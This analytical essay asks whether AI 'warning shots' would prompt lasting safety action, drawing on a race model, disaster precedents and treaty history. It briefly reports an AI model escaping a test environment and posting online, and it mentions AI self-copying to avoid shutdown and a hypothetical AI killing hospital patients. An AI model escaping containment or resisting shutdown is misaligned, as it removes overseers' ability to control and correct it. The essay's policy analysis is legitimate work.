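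Competition gives each AI company a reason to relax before its rivals do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything human minds can. Tan argues that the size of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone does not affect the decision to go first.

Suppose two companies could each release a powerful system. Whichever releases first earns $100 billion if the release goes well, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company $D$ billion. A company that waits earns nothing, because its rival releases anyway, and it still faces the same risk of catastrophe.

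| Choice | Expected result, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Release first | $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1D$ |
| Wait while the rival releases | $-0.1D$ |

Releasing is better by $90 billion, whatever $D$ is. If a warning shot persuaded both companies that the chance of catastrophe was 50%, releasing would still be better by $50 billion. Tan therefore expects warning shots to fail unless someone changes the payoffs. At the original 10% risk, a penalty on the company that caused the catastrophe would have to exceed $900 billion to make waiting better, and few companies could pay that. Making the winner give the loser half its prize would also remove the advantage of going first.

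The result depends on the strong assumptions that the rival will release anyway and that coming second is worth nothing. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which companies that have not yet started racing can cooperate stably if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of being first. OpenAI also paused training after the Hugging Face incident, so a warning shot can slow a company for at least a few months. Tan's model better explains why the pause might end early than why it happened.

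People also dispute who or what is to blame for an AI incident, whereas the cause of a flooded house is clear. After the Hugging Face breach, some commentary, including an essay in Lawfare, described OpenAI's account as partly advertising. If government officials disagree about the cause of an incident, they will find it harder to agree on a rule.

### Would a warning shot change anything?

Some people who worry about AI think disasters are the wrong comparison. A flood or an oil spill rarely threatens the politicians who decide how to respond, so they can wait until one happens before they act. An AI catastrophe could kill them, and if they came to believe that, they might treat AI like the threat of war and act before any disaster. Concern about AI has also grown for years without a disaster.

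The alarm of 2023 shows that the second point is correct. The comparison with war is less encouraging. Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and they responded by building them. The United States and the Soviet Union later said they wanted to get rid of them but never agreed on how. American leaders also lost interest in AI safety after 2023. They may not have believed that their own lives were at risk. If so, the theory hasn't been tested, but it also can't predict much until leaders believe they are in danger.

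Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop companies from building AI much smarter than people, expect the world to dismiss repeated warnings. In *The Lemoine Effect*, published online with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, and too early. Others correctly dismiss it, which makes the alarm hard to raise again even when the technology has advanced enough to justify it. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient.

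Their companion piece, *Will there be warning shots?*, adds that a clear disaster would probably come from a fairly weak AI. If a terrorist used such an AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that they needed to build better models quickly to defend against the next attack. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident was a possible cause.

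The events of 2026 count against a strong version of the Lemoine effect, in which ignoring one warning makes the next easier to ignore. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages, and few people reacted. Yet after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused training and several governments opened inquiries. This isn't a clean test, because only the July incident harmed another company. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a minor disaster might lead to strong action if enough officials were ready for it. They cite the invasion of Iraq as a precedent, because some American officials already wanted it before the September 11 attacks gave them an opportunity.

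Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, also thinks people have to understand the danger beforehand to recognize an incident as a warning. *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) imagines an AI that kills several thousand hospital patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

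People's prior beliefs also affect how far they change their minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. Finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down would have changed their views the most. It would have raised the skeptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but someone who puts the risk at 1% may still see no need for drastic action.

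The disaster record supports preparing in advance more than it supports any of the other positions. Years of earlier study probably helped the Dutch act faster than Britain after the 1953 flood, while California's hurried insurance fund lasted only a year. But having a plan ready mostly affects how quickly a government acts. It doesn't ensure that the plan is good or that the protection will last.

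Preparation seems to matter even more for international agreements. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, countries took only five months to agree on two treaties, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had technical experts and included the Soviet Union. The cause was also clear, and radioactive fallout had crossed many borders. When scientists found the ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations was already working on ozone depletion, and chemical companies had substitutes for the damaging gases. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

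An AI incident would meet few of these conditions today. No international body has comparable authority over AI, and the leading countries are competing to build it, so a binding treaty within a year or two looks unlikely, even after a serious incident. But the historical cases are too few and too famous to show which condition matters most. Fukushima received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, perhaps partly because the 1986 treaties already existed.

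Clear blame isn't always necessary either. According to AI Impacts, opposition to genetically modified food rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep contributed to this, though neither had much to do with genetically modified crops. National bans followed, and AI Impacts described an effective moratorium as still in place in 2023. The public could similarly turn against AI because of job losses or an accident involving a simple system, and the resulting restrictions might last longer than a careful response to a more relevant warning.

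### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The response to the Hugging Face breach will provide the first real test of this forecast.

| What to watch | Would suggest a longer response | Would suggest a shorter one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's extra monitoring | It grows as models improve | OpenAI cuts it to save computing power |
| Audits under the White House accord | Auditors report problems and companies fix them | Companies miss deadlines without consequences |
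| Congress | It passes a law and funds a regulator | It holds hearings but passes nothing |
| The next similar breach | Companies and officials react as strongly as in July | They treat it as routine |
| Old test runs | Companies keep searching them for incidents | Disclosures stop because nobody is looking |

Soon after the breach, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 organizations promised to share security tools. Platformer described it as mostly a lobbying effort for openly released models. If the alliance is still producing useful tools in 2028, voluntary cooperation will have lasted longer than the behavior of companies near hurricanes would suggest.

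The model gives a simple benchmark for anything countable, such as safety staff or computing power for monitoring. If 70% of the increase survives each year, 49% should be left after two years. If three-quarters were left, the yearly survival rate would be about 87%, a much slower decay than for flood insurance. If only a quarter were left, the rate would be 50%. Outsiders can do this calculation only if AI companies publish the figures.

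Government commitments will be harder to judge at the end of 2028, because an accord still in force then will not yet have been tested by the change of president in January 2029.
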